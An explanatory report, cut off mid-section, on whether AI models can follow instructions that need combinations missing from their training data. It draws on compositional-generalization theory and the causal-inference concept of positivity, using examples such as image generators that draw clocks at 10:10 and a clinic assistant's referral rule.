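# Can AI models follow instructions that call for combinations missing from their training data?

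## What it means for a request to lie outside the training data

A text-to-image model learns to draw pictures from written descriptions by training on a very large collection of captioned images. In an example from Cazzaniga's *It's Always 10:10* (2026), the prompt called for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and the generator MAI Image 2.5 drew every one at 10:10. Watch advertisers have set the hands to that time for decades, so the model's training photographs presumably show it far more often than any other. Cazzaniga calls this explanation plausible but did not test it. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) describes other generators that also default to common positions of the hands.

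A model's default is the output it gives when a request leaves a feature open. For clocks, the default time is often 10:10. This becomes a problem when the default appears even though the user specified something else. Language models could have a similar problem if a developer gives one a rule that calls for behaviour it was never trained on. Whether models can follow such instructions is largely an empirical question, but a request can lie outside the training data in several different ways, and evidence about one may be of little use for judging another.

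### A grid of shapes and colours

Suppose a model learns to draw single coloured shapes, with four possible shapes (say circle, square, triangle and star) and eight possible colours. A table with a row for each shape and a column for each colour has 32 cells. Each cell is a configuration, which is a combination of features that a request specifies for the output, such as "a green star". Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on a grid of this size in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*.

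If a cell is empty, the training data has no pictures of that shape in that colour. The training support is the set of cases that have a probability above zero in the distribution the training data came from. In this example, it is the set of filled cells. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in training, so 24 filled cells out of 32 make 75% coverage. Coverage is easy to confuse with the number of examples of each combination. If 10,000 pictures are spread evenly over 24 cells, each cell gets about 417. If they are spread evenly over 16 cells, each gets 625, but coverage falls to 50%.

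If experimenters keep green stars out of training but leave in red stars and green circles, the green star is a held-out combination. Both of its parts must appear somewhere in the training data, because otherwise the test would involve an unseen colour or shape and not just an unseen pairing. Sethi and colleagues build this requirement into their grids, so a grid with eight colours needs at least eight filled cells, at least one for each colour.

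Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, state formally when a problem is of this kind. Let P be the distribution of training cases and Q the distribution of test cases, and describe each case by its components z₁ to z_K (in the grid K is 2, for shape and colour). P has "compositional support" with respect to Q if

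supp P(zₖ) = supp Q(zₖ) for every k,

where P(zₖ) is the distribution of component k taken by itself and "supp" stands for its support. Every shape that comes up in the test must occur somewhere in training, and so must every colour. The condition requires nothing of the pairs. A very sparse grid can meet it: fill the whole star row and the whole green column, leave everything else empty, and the condition holds with 11 cells filled and 21 empty. Wiedemer and colleagues' main illustration has this cross shape, with two small figures of which one always stays in a fixed form while the other varies. Note that the condition only sorts problems into kinds. Whether a model can work out the 21 missing cells depends on further assumptions.

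Size has intermediate values, unlike shape and colour when they are treated as plain categories. Sethi and colleagues train on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. A request for a radius of 12.5 then requires interpolation (handling an unseen value inside the training range), and a request for a radius of 25 requires extrapolation (handling a value beyond that range). A request can also pair an out-of-range size with a missing combination, such as a very large green star when the training grid has no green stars. Sethi and colleagues also use "interpolation" for held-out combinations whose parts are all in range, while Wiedemer and colleagues reserve it for a gap in the range of a single component, which they treat as a separate problem. The narrower usage is less confusing.

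Real requests do not come already divided into parts, so the same request can count as interpolation or as compositional generalization, depending on which features one takes to be the parts. Güzelant and colleagues describe a clock by the angles of its two hands. At 2:35 the hour hand stands 77.5° clockwise from the 12 and the minute hand 210°. On a working clock, the exact position of the hour hand fixes the minute hand, so no other time puts the hour hand at 77.5°, and a data set without 2:35 would lack that angle as well as the pairing. If the hands are described more coarsely, as "hour hand between the 2 and the 3" and "minute hand on the 7", 2:35 becomes a combination whose parts appear separately at 2:10 and at 4:35.

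### Missing outputs, missing wordings and missing pairings

The grid describes only pictures. Training examples for an image generator also include text, so the data can have gaps that don't appear as empty cells.

The most obvious gap is a missing output, where no picture in the data shows a green star, whatever its caption. With a missing wording, the data has many green stars captioned as such, but the user asks for "a five-pointed figure the colour of grass", and the model has to connect unfamiliar words to a familiar picture. A missing pairing is harder to spot, because the data contains both the words and the picture but never together. For example, green stars may appear only in photographs captioned "Christmas decorations", while the words "green star" appear only in captions to pictures of something else.

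For clocks, a missing output is the least likely of these. A twelve-hour dial has 720 distinct minutes, so if ordinary snapshots catch clocks at random moments, about one in 720 shows 2:35, and a million such snapshots would include nearly 1,400 of them. Photographs of clocks at 2:35 surely exist, and a generator that draws 10:10 instead may have enough of them in its training data but too few captions that mention the time.

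Kamath, Hessel and colleagues give a reason to expect this in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026). People describing a picture leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant, which is called reporting bias. For example, "At the game today!" is a more natural caption than a count of the people standing behind the field. Kamath and colleagues did not look at clocks, but a shop listing a watch has much more reason to give the brand than the time on the dial.

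Some of Cazzaniga's images fit this reading. The requested time appears in digits, for instance in the date window of a watch, while the hands stay at 10:10, as if the model had picked up the characters but never learned to connect them to the angles of the hands. These images are only suggestive, because a strong default could produce the same result by overriding a connection that the model did learn.

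A developer can fix a missing pairing by writing better captions for pictures already in the collection, but this would not help with a missing output. Similarly, a model that correctly draws the grass-coloured figure has shown that it can handle new words, but its success is no evidence that it could draw a green star if it had never seen one.

### Rare and never

A configuration with a probability of one in ten million should turn up about 100 times in a billion images and about 1,000 times in ten billion. If its probability is zero, collecting more images from the same source will never produce it. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, calls the requirement that rules out such zeros positivity. Wiedemer and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that much existing theory covers training and test distributions that share a support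 (the set of cases that can occur) and differ only in how often each case occurs. Compositional generalization is a harder problem because the support itself changes.

Something rare in the training data can still appear in many examples. LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of its captions really express one of the spatial relations they searched for, such as one thing being to the left of another, but that is still about two million captions. Rarity can also cause failures. A few thousand images of clocks at 2:35 may have little influence on a model compared with the many advertising images of clocks at 10:10. If a model fails to draw 2:35 for that reason, the request was still inside its training data.

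A combination can be missing from a data set even when its probability is above zero. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each image, a data set of a million images will contain no example of it about 37% of the time, since (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power 10⁶ is roughly 1/e. A model trained on that data set is the same whether the combination was missing by chance or because it could not occur, but more data could supply examples only in the first case. If a developer's filter removes every image of a certain class before training, that class has probability zero in the training distribution, however common it is on the web.

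### Undisclosed training data

Sorting a commercial model's failures into these kinds requires knowing what its training data contained, which companies rarely disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.69, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which is close to the information needed here. Letting anyone download a model's weights (its numerical parameters) for free does not solve the problem. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did so and averaged 30.

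Recent laws have not changed this much. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline". The resulting documents are far too coarse to show whether a given cell was empty. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the main entry for images consists of a size band, "More than 1 billion images", and a sentence about sources, filtering and broad subjects such as natural scenes, people and diagrams. GPT-6 Astra produces text, but Getty Images' summary for its image generator is hardly more helpful on this point, giving a count of 479 million and the origin, licensed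 stock. For some other generators, including two versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker *GPAI Training Transparency* lists a summary as mandatory and reports finding none.

Developers may not disclose more detail about their training data soon. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright lawsuits give them a reason to stay vague. The AI company xAI is fighting the California law in court, partly because it says the law exposes trade secrets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported no ruling on xAI's appeal as of November 28. Even with a complete list of training images, somebody would have to read the clock dials, because captions seldom mention the time shown.

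This is why experiments on small models are more informative than their size might suggest. Sethi and colleagues argue that when the training distribution is hidden, a good score doesn't show whether a model generalized or retrieved familiar patterns. A bad score is just as ambiguous, since the configuration may have been absent, rare, or present but not described in the right words. They therefore train models from scratch on pictures generated by explicit rules, so that they know whether each test case lies inside the support of the training distribution. These pictures are much simpler than natural images, with basic shapes on a canvas 64 pixels square, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings carry over.

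### From captions to safety rules

Initial training on bulk text teaches a language model to continue a passage in a likely way. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and rules, using examples of good responses or rewards for them. Developers write some of this material or have other models produce it. For example, according to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, models may generate examples for instruction following and safety.

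Post-training data also has a support. The grid can be redrawn with four ways of responding as the rows (answer in full, answer with a warning, refer the user to a person, refuse) and eight subjects of conversation as the columns. Some cells will contain many examples, such as full answers about cooking and refusals about weapons. An allergy clinic might set up an assistant and write a safety specification for it, which is one or more written rules for what an AI system must and must not do. One rule forbids the assistant to suggest recipes and requires it to refer all recipe questions to the dietitian. The training data includes many recipe questions, and it includes referrals to a person, but perhaps never the two together, and the model's default is to give the recipe.

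Sentences much like "please ask the dietitian about that" are surely somewhere in the bulk text, so the output itself need not be missing. The exact wording of the clinic's rule is probably new. The training data may also contain no example that pairs this sort of rule with this sort of answer, and the clinic has no way to check. Such cases are probably not unusual, because people tend to write a new safety rule when they don't want the behaviour that a model's training made familiar.

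## What causal inference says about cases that never occur in the data

If a hospital never gives a drug to its sickest patients, its records show how those patients do without the drug but not how they would do with it. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, and some of their results also apply to instructions absent from a model's training data.

### Treatments, covariates and potential outcomes

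Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a drug raises the chance of recovery. The treatment, written A, is 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for patients who don't. The covariates, written X, are facts about each patient from before the treatment, such as how severe the illness is. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, but the records show only one of them. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all patients.

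The propensity score is the probability that a patient with covariates x takes the drug:

e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x).

Positivity, or overlap, requires that 0 < e(x) < 1 for every kind of patient in the population. Researchers usually combine it with two other assumptions. Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment that the patient actually had. No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same covariates, taking the drug is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Under all three, as Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, set out, the average effect equals

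E[ E(Y | A = 1, X) − E(Y | A = 0, X) ].

The formula compares treated with untreated patients of each kind, then averages over the kinds. Statisticians then call the effect identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, regardless of sample size. If positivity fails, some kind of patient has no treated group or no untreated group, so the formula is missing a comparison it needs.

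### An example with 1,000 patients

Here are the records of 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Took the drug | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 300 | 80% | 60% |
| Severe | 400 | 0 | no data | 30% |

A raw comparison would be misleading. The recovery rate was 80% with the drug and about 43% without it, but the untreated group includes all the severe patients. Among mild patients alone, the drug adds 20 points. For severe patients, let r be the share who would recover if they took it. The average effect is then

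0.6 × (0.80 − 0.60) + 0.4 × (r − 0.30) = 0.4r.

The records fit any value of r from 0 to 1, so the average effect could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points. They fit even r = 0, where the drug would stop every severe patient from recovering.

Collecting more patients of the same kinds wouldn't help. With a million patients in the same proportions, the standard error of the 80% figure would fall from 2.3 points to less than 0.1, but none of the new patients would be both severe and treated, so r would be as uncertain as before. Susmann and colleagues prove more generally that when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of the population with no chance of getting one of the two options. Here that share is 40%, regardless of sample size.

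A range can still be useful if the empty cell is small. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients were severe, the same calculation would put the average effect between 15 and 25 points. That would establish that the drug helps on average, but not that it helps severe patients.

### Structural and random violations

A structural violation of positivity occurs when some kind of patient cannot get one of the treatment options. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, whom current guidelines exclude from clot-dissolving treatment. A random violation occurs when some kind of patient could have received an option but, by chance, no patient of that kind in the sample did.

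The same data can come from a population in which a combination is impossible or from one in which it is only rare. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) presents a table of 246 people in which all 15 members of one group took the action under study. The paper describes two populations that could have produced this table. In one, members of that group cannot avoid the action. In the other, each has a 1% chance of avoiding it, so a group of 15 would contain nobody who avoided it about 86% of the time. To tell the two populations apart, a researcher has to know something about how people came to take the action.

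Zivich and colleagues describe structural violations as a problem of identifiability and random ones as a problem of estimability. A bigger sample tends to fix a random violation if the covariates are a few simple categories, but not if one of them is continuous, such as exact age, because no sample contains every value. The boundary between structural and random violations is slightly blurred in practice. Doctors sometimes give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability isn't strictly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still treat this case as structural.

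Probabilities near zero also cause problems. Inverse probability weighting, a common method, counts each treated patient 1/e(x) times so that the treated patients represent all patients of their kind. A treated mild patient gets a weight of 2, because 300 treated patients represent 600. For severe patients the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

Suppose instead that each severe patient had a 1% chance of taking the drug. About four of the 400 would take it, each with a weight of 100, and every recovery among those four would raise the estimated average effect by 10 points. If only one took it, and the researcher estimated e(x) as 1/400, the result would be roughly 0 or roughly 40, depending on whether that person recovered. More data does help here. With 100,000 patients, around 400 severe patients would take the drug, and the standard error from this source would fall to about one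 point. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (Xu, Gruber and van der Laan, 2026) reports that targeted maximum likelihood, a newer and widely used family of estimators, can still be sensitive to extreme weights in finite samples.

### What happens with many covariates

Severity is a single covariate with two values, but a real medical record may contain hundreds of covariates. Including more of them usually makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve.

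D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study strict overlap, which requires η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition for their guarantees. D'Amour and colleagues prove that it limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. In the simple case of two groups of equal size and p uncorrelated covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, the difference in means, averaged over the covariates, can be at most

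√( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ) / √p.

For η = 0.1 this is about 2.67/√p. With 10 covariates, the groups can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 covariates, the limit is 0.08, so the groups must look almost as similar as if someone had assigned the drug by lottery. Intuitively, each covariate on which the groups differ helps predict who took the drug. With enough independent covariates of this kind, one could predict treatment almost perfectly for some patients, so their propensity scores would be close to 0 or 1.

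The limit need not tighten if the covariates are so strongly correlated that a thousand of them carry little more information than a handful. Another exception is when treatment depends only on a short summary of the covariates, such as a few of them or a hidden category, because overlap on that summary is then enough to ensure overlap on the whole set.

### Is every new input outside the data?

A similar problem appears in machine learning, where an input may have thousands of dimensions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation and extrapolation using the convex hull of a data set. For points on a flat board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. They call a new input interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. This report used the terms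 differently earlier, for the range of a single feature.

In high dimensions, almost no new points fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. It takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d samples before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull, which is about 11 trillion samples for 100 dimensions. They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they used 10 randomly chosen dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, 1% did. Image classifiers perform well anyway, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalize.

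An input can be inside the support of the training data but outside its hull. A new photograph from the same source as the training photographs is inside the support by definition, yet it almost certainly lies outside the hull of any realistic sample. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly notes in an appendix that with high-dimensional data, a model has to extrapolate beyond the hull even when the distribution has not changed. If "outside the training data" meant outside the hull, it would therefore apply to nearly every request and be useless for predicting failures. An input can also be inside the hull but outside the support, such as a medium-sized shape in a medium shade when the data set contains only small and large shapes, each in dark and bright shades.

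The term "outside the support" separates some inputs from others only after someone has chosen how to describe them. Almost every image is new when described pixel by pixel, but when images are described by shape and colour, most have combinations that appear in the data and a few may have combinations that don't. The description must include the features that determine the right output. Assuming that it does is a substantive assumption, much like assuming that treatment depends only on a short summary of a patient's record.

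How far a case lies outside the training data may also be informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull of the training set, but only to a limited extent. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) concerns where to trust a fitted model, and discusses enlarging the hull because the plain one may be too conservative.

### Remedies and what they cost

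When positivity fails, researchers can drop the problem cases, change the question, or add an assumption. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe the responses they review as trading some closeness to the original question for identifiability.

Trimming removes patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the patient example, it removes the 40% with severe illness, so the estimated effect of 20 points is a good estimate only for patients with mild illness. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) point out that this can make a study less useful to policymakers, who may care about the whole population. With many covariates, trimming can also remove almost everybody. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the best possible classifier could guess who took the drug with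 99% accuracy, trimming to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would keep at most 10% of patients.

Overlap weighting and truncation are gentler alternatives to trimming. Overlap weights multiply each kind of patient's contribution by e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is largest when the probability of treatment is 50% and falls to zero when it is 0% or 100%. Severe patients in the example are therefore excluded again. Truncation keeps everyone but caps the weights. In the version with a 1% chance of treatment, a cap of 10 would reduce each weight of 100 to 10, making the estimate steadier but biased. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that truncation keeps the original target population while trimming changes it. Truncation can't help with the original records, though, because they contain no treated severe patients whose weights could be capped.

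Researchers can also keep all the patients and change the question. Zivich and colleagues suggest studying plans that give people only options they could have had. One such plan treats every mild patient and no severe ones. Compared with treating nobody, it would raise recovery in the whole population by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and researchers can calculate this from the records. The result is useful to a hospital that will keep withholding the drug from severe patients, but not to one deciding whether to start giving it to them.

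To answer the original question with a single number, one has to extrapolate using a model. Here are three fairly ordinary assumptions about severe patients:

| Assumption | Severe patients who would recover with the drug | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| The drug adds the same 20 points | 50% | 20 points |
| The drug multiplies the recovery rate by the same factor | 40% | 16 points |
| The drug multiplies the odds of recovery by the same factor | 53% | 21 points |

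All three fit the records exactly, so more records of the same kinds could not help us choose between them. Their similar answers are not much reassurance either, because all three assume that the drug helps severe patients roughly as it helps mild ones, and it might harm severe patients.

Flexible machine-learning methods still need assumptions. Zivich and colleagues estimated propensity scores for their table with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. How the forest handled the gap depended on the minimum number of people required in each final branch. With a minimum of ten, the estimates were close to those of a simple regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a probability of zero for the problem group, which made the weights undefined again.

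Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, propose a way to see how much a study's main finding depends on the assumption. They limit how fast outcomes can change as the covariates change. They then raise that limit until the finding fails, and compare it with the rates observed where there is data. A crude version works for the patient example. Suppose the finding is that the average effect is at least 10 points. It fails only if r is below 25%, which means that recovery with the drug falls by more than 55 points between mild and severe patients, compared with 30 points without the drug. Whether the drug could lose its benefit that quickly is a specific medical question.

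### When the treatment is a text

Some researchers study texts as treatments, asking how a feature of a text changes what readers think. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) ask whether military experience makes a political candidate more appealing. In their design, a language model writes candidate biographies from randomly assigned prompts, some of which ask for military experience, and survey respondents rate the candidates from 0 to 100. They applied the method to data from an existing experiment on candidate biographies and found that military experience significantly affects ratings.

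Biographies with a military background may also differ in education, family or length. Imai and Nakamura therefore adjust for other features of the text, using the language model's internal representation of it. But the full representation determines whether the biography mentions military service, so the propensity score given that representation is always exactly 0 or 1, and there is no overlap. They instead learn a smaller summary that captures the other features relevant to the ratings and leaves out the military background. This requires separability, roughly the assumption that one could change the military background while holding those other features fixed.

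*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) describes the same problem as a tradeoff between fidelity and overlap. A more detailed representation of the rest of the text leaves out less that could bias the estimate, but it also makes it more likely that some kinds of text almost always or almost never appear with the feature, which leads to extreme weights.

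Generating texts on demand may not fill empty cells, even though a researcher can request a biography with an unusual combination of features. Imai and Nakamura warn that a prompt for one concept may also shift others that are correlated with it in real-world text. For example, a prompt for military experience might also change the candidate's education, so the intended cell could stay sparse.

### Instructions as treatments: an analogy

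Instruction following can be described in the same terms. The instruction is the treatment, the rest of the context supplies the covariates, and the model's output is the outcome. This is an analogy, and it does not establish that the theorems above apply to language models.

The allergy clinic's rule sends all recipe questions to the dietitian. For some subjects, the training data may contain conversations both with and without a rule that sends the user to a person, and those subjects are like the mild patients. Recipe questions are like the severe patients if the training data contains them only without such a rule.

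The analogy holds in that the training examples alone do not determine what a model does in the empty cell. One model might obey referral rules on every subject, and another might obey them on every subject except recipes. If no training example combines a recipe question with a referral rule, both models fit the data equally well. Another million examples of the same kinds would not distinguish them, just as another million patients would not reveal r. Expecting the clinic's assistant to obey because it has seen many rules means assuming that its behaviour carries over from one subject to another. Trimming would mean trusting the assistant only on subjects where its training included such rules, which defeats the purpose of writing a new rule.

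The comparison with drug treatment fails in other respects. An instruction describes the output it calls for, whereas nobody can tell from a drug's name whether severely ill patients will recover. The clinic knows the right answer to a recipe question and is unsure only whether the model will give it.

A language model also learns structure from other data. Bulk text contains a lot about dietitians and referrals, and training on other rules may have given the model a general tendency to apply a rule whatever the subject. Relying on this structure resembles extrapolating with a statistical model, except that nobody has written down or checked the assumption. Under some structural assumptions, the filled cells determine the empty ones, so an empty cell alone is not a reason to predict failure.

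The most important difference is probably that the clinic can test the model directly. To learn r, someone must give the drug to severe patients, which may be dangerous. But the clinic can ask its assistant 500 recipe questions in an afternoon, with the rule in place, and count the failures. If the questions are a random sample of what patients will ask and the assistant makes no mistakes, the clinic can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

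That figure applies only to questions like the ones in the sample. A patient might ask in another language or ask for a short story in which a character reads out a recipe. If the test contained nothing similar, those cases are empty cells in the test data, and the clinic again needs an assumption to draw any conclusion about them.

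## When the parts are enough to infer a missing combination

Filled cells can determine an empty one if the parts combine in a simple enough way. Several theorems give conditions that could count as "simple enough", and most of them build on an idea that applies even to a table with four cells.

### A table with one empty cell

Suppose a trip across town takes this many minutes:

| | Dry | Rain |
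|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10 | 14 |
| Bicycle | 13 | ? |

If the effects are additive, rain adds four minutes for every vehicle, so the bicycle takes 17 minutes in the rain. Under this assumption, the empty cell equals the sum of its two neighbours minus the cell diagonally opposite: 14 + 13 − 10 = 17.

If vehicle and weather can interact, any travel time for the cyclist in the rain fits the known times, just as any recovery rate fitted the hospital's records when positivity failed. Rain might slow the bus only because more people drive, and the cyclist might still need 13 minutes, or the cyclist might have to get off and walk, and need 40.

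### Linked and unlinked patterns

The same reasoning works on the grid of four shapes and eight colours. If a pen plotter takes a fixed time to trace each shape and a fixed time to fetch each coloured pen, the time for a picture is the sum of the two. There are 12 unknown times, but adding a second to every tracing time and taking a second off every fetching time leaves all the totals unchanged. The totals therefore depend on only 4 + 8 − 1 = 11 independent numbers, so 11 seen cells can be enough to determine all 32.

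They are enough only if they link every row and column. This means that every row and column contains a seen cell, and that one can get from any seen cell to any other by moving between seen cells in the same row or column. The cross made of the star row and the green column is linked:

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple | Brown | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | | | | ● | | | | |
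| Square | | | | ● | | | | |
| Triangle | | | | ● | | | | |
| Star | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The time for a red circle is the time for a green circle, minus the time for a green star, plus the time for a red star. Every other empty cell can be filled in the same way.

The next pattern has more seen cells, 16 instead of 11, but it is unlinked:

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple | Brown | Grey |
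|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Square | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Triangle | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Star | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |

If we add five seconds to the tracing times of circles and squares and subtract five seconds from the fetching times of the first four colours, all 16 seen totals stay the same, but a blue circle takes five seconds longer and a red triangle five seconds less. Both versions fit the data equally well, so none of the 16 empty cells can be inferred, even though the effects add. Observing one more combination, such as a blue circle, would be enough to determine the other 15.

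High coverage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring a missing combination. The linked pattern covers only 11 cells, or 34% of the grid, while the unlinked one covers 50%. However, only about 6.5% of the roughly 129 million ways to choose 11 cells from this grid link everything.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of these results. When there are many attributes, a small random sample of combinations is enough to determine the rest. With m attributes of d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws determine every combination with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. For five attributes of ten values each, about 1,660 draws are enough to determine all 100,000 combinations with at least 90% probability (c = 10).

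### From numbers to pictures

Many different pictures show a waterbird on land, so the content of that cell is a probability distribution and not a number. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the distribution of pictures x, given two attributes z₁ and z₂, has the form

p(x | z₁, z₂) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂)) / Z(z₁, z₂),

where E₁ and E₂ score how badly a picture fits each attribute, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the probability is then a sum of separate terms, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the picture, so the recipe for the four-cell table applies to it. Waterbirds on water, landbirds on water and landbirds on land together determine what pictures of waterbirds on land look like.

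This theorem also requires a perfect fit to the training distributions, including for pictures that almost never occur in them. A photograph with a forest background is extremely unlikely among pictures of waterbirds on water, yet the calculation uses its exact probability there, which no finite data set could supply. The assumption can still be useful in practice. When Mahajan and colleagues removed one of the four groups from training, a classifier built around the assumption averaged 79% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 43% for ordinary training.

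Wiedemer and colleagues take a different route. In their setup, a picture comes from

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each component function φₖ draws one part and the composition function C puts the parts together. In their main example, φ₁ and φ₂ each draw a small figure, and C lays one over the other. The individual figures can be as complicated as one likes, because all the interaction between them happens in C.

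Compositional support requires every component value in the test to occur in training, but this is not enough. If the front figure always covers the left half of the one behind, the training pictures contain no information about that half, and a new combination may expose it. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a condition called sufficient support. For each value of each component, there must be a finite set of training cases with that value for which the sum of the derivatives ∂C/∂φₖ has full rank. Roughly, every detail of a component must affect the picture in at least one of those cases. For the overlaid figures, each pixel of the back figure must be visible at least once.

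Their theorem then guarantees that a model matching the true process on the training distribution also matches it on the new combinations. Besides the two support conditions, the theorem assumes that the functions are smooth enough, that the model's components agree with the true ones at one starting point, and that the model has the correct C built in. The last assumption is the most demanding. Wiedemer and colleagues consider it approximately true for objects in a scene, but say that for language the composition function is unknown and would have to be learned.

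They also trained two networks on a cross-shaped set of pictures, widened slightly to meet the sufficient-support condition. Both fitted the training distribution well. On the full range of combinations, the network with C built in explained 95% of the variance, while the one without it did worse than always guessing the average picture. The training pictures were therefore compatible with both right and wrong predictions for unseen combinations, and the architecture determined which the network made. In a variant with transparency, the network with C built in generalized even though sufficient support fails there, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for generalization but not necessary.

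These networks received the true position, shape and colour of each figure as input. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) gives conditions under which a model can recover such factors from the pictures alone. It covers pictures made by adding together one image per object, and proves that a suitable model can recombine the factors into pictures it has never seen.

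The parts of most interesting combinations interact, so a picture of a peacock eating rice is more than a picture of a peacock added to a picture of rice. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) break these concepts into smaller ones. A model can learn how a beak interacts with rice from pictures of chickens eating rice, and what a peacock's tail looks like from other pictures of peacocks. Under the paper's theorem, a model can infer a new combination if, for every hidden variable in the process that generates pictures, some training combination already covers the inputs that variable will receive. Different training combinations can cover different variables. The condition is easier to meet when each variable has few inputs, because fewer things must have occurred together. But the inference relies on a peacock's beak interacting with rice the same way a chicken's does,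 which pictures of peacocks eating rice might have contradicted.

### Treating two things as the same

Additivity is often simply false. In the next grid, the output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and two of the eight cells are missing from training:

| First two inputs | Third input is 0 | Third input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | missing (correct answer: 1) | 0 |
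| 1, 1 | missing (correct answer: 0) | 1 |

Changing the third input raises the output in the first row and lowers it in the second, so the effects don't add. But the gaps can still be filled by comparing rows. The rows "0, 1" and "1, 0" agree in the right-hand column. If these two rows are interchangeable, they must also agree in the left-hand column, so the missing entry there is 1. By the same reasoning, the last row would be identical to the first.

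The example comes from *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025), which proposes a necessary and sufficient condition for provable generalization to new combinations. The condition has three parts. First, the network's steps must match the task's steps, which here means combining the first two inputs into an intermediate value and then combining that value with the third. Second, the intermediate value must be unambiguous, meaning the network never uses one code for two cases that the task treats differently. Third, it must be minimal, meaning the network doesn't use several codes where the task needs one. In the example, a minimal network has only two codes for the four rows. A network with four codes could fit all six training cells and still output anything in the two missing ones.

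Li trained small networks on this task 25 times per version. With all three parts in place, the networks got both missing cells right every time. An ordinary network got both wrong every time, and so did networks that lacked any one of the parts. To remove the second part, Li deleted the top two cells of the right-hand column from the training data. The rule "copy the second input" then fits all the remaining data but gives the wrong answer in both of the originally missing cells.

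Li proves that the condition is sufficient by a step-by-step induction through the network. This result deserves more weight than the proof that the condition is necessary, because only the necessity proof uses the paper's two special assumptions. The first is that the network gets every training case right. The second is that a network can provably generalize only if each of its modules received, during training, every input it will receive in the test, or if something equivalent holds.

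Given both, the necessity proof is short, because the network's own computation counts as a correct structure for the task and trivially lines up with itself. So this half of the theorem doesn't show that a network has to copy the structure a person would write down. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, but it can't check whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### How much data pattern matching needs

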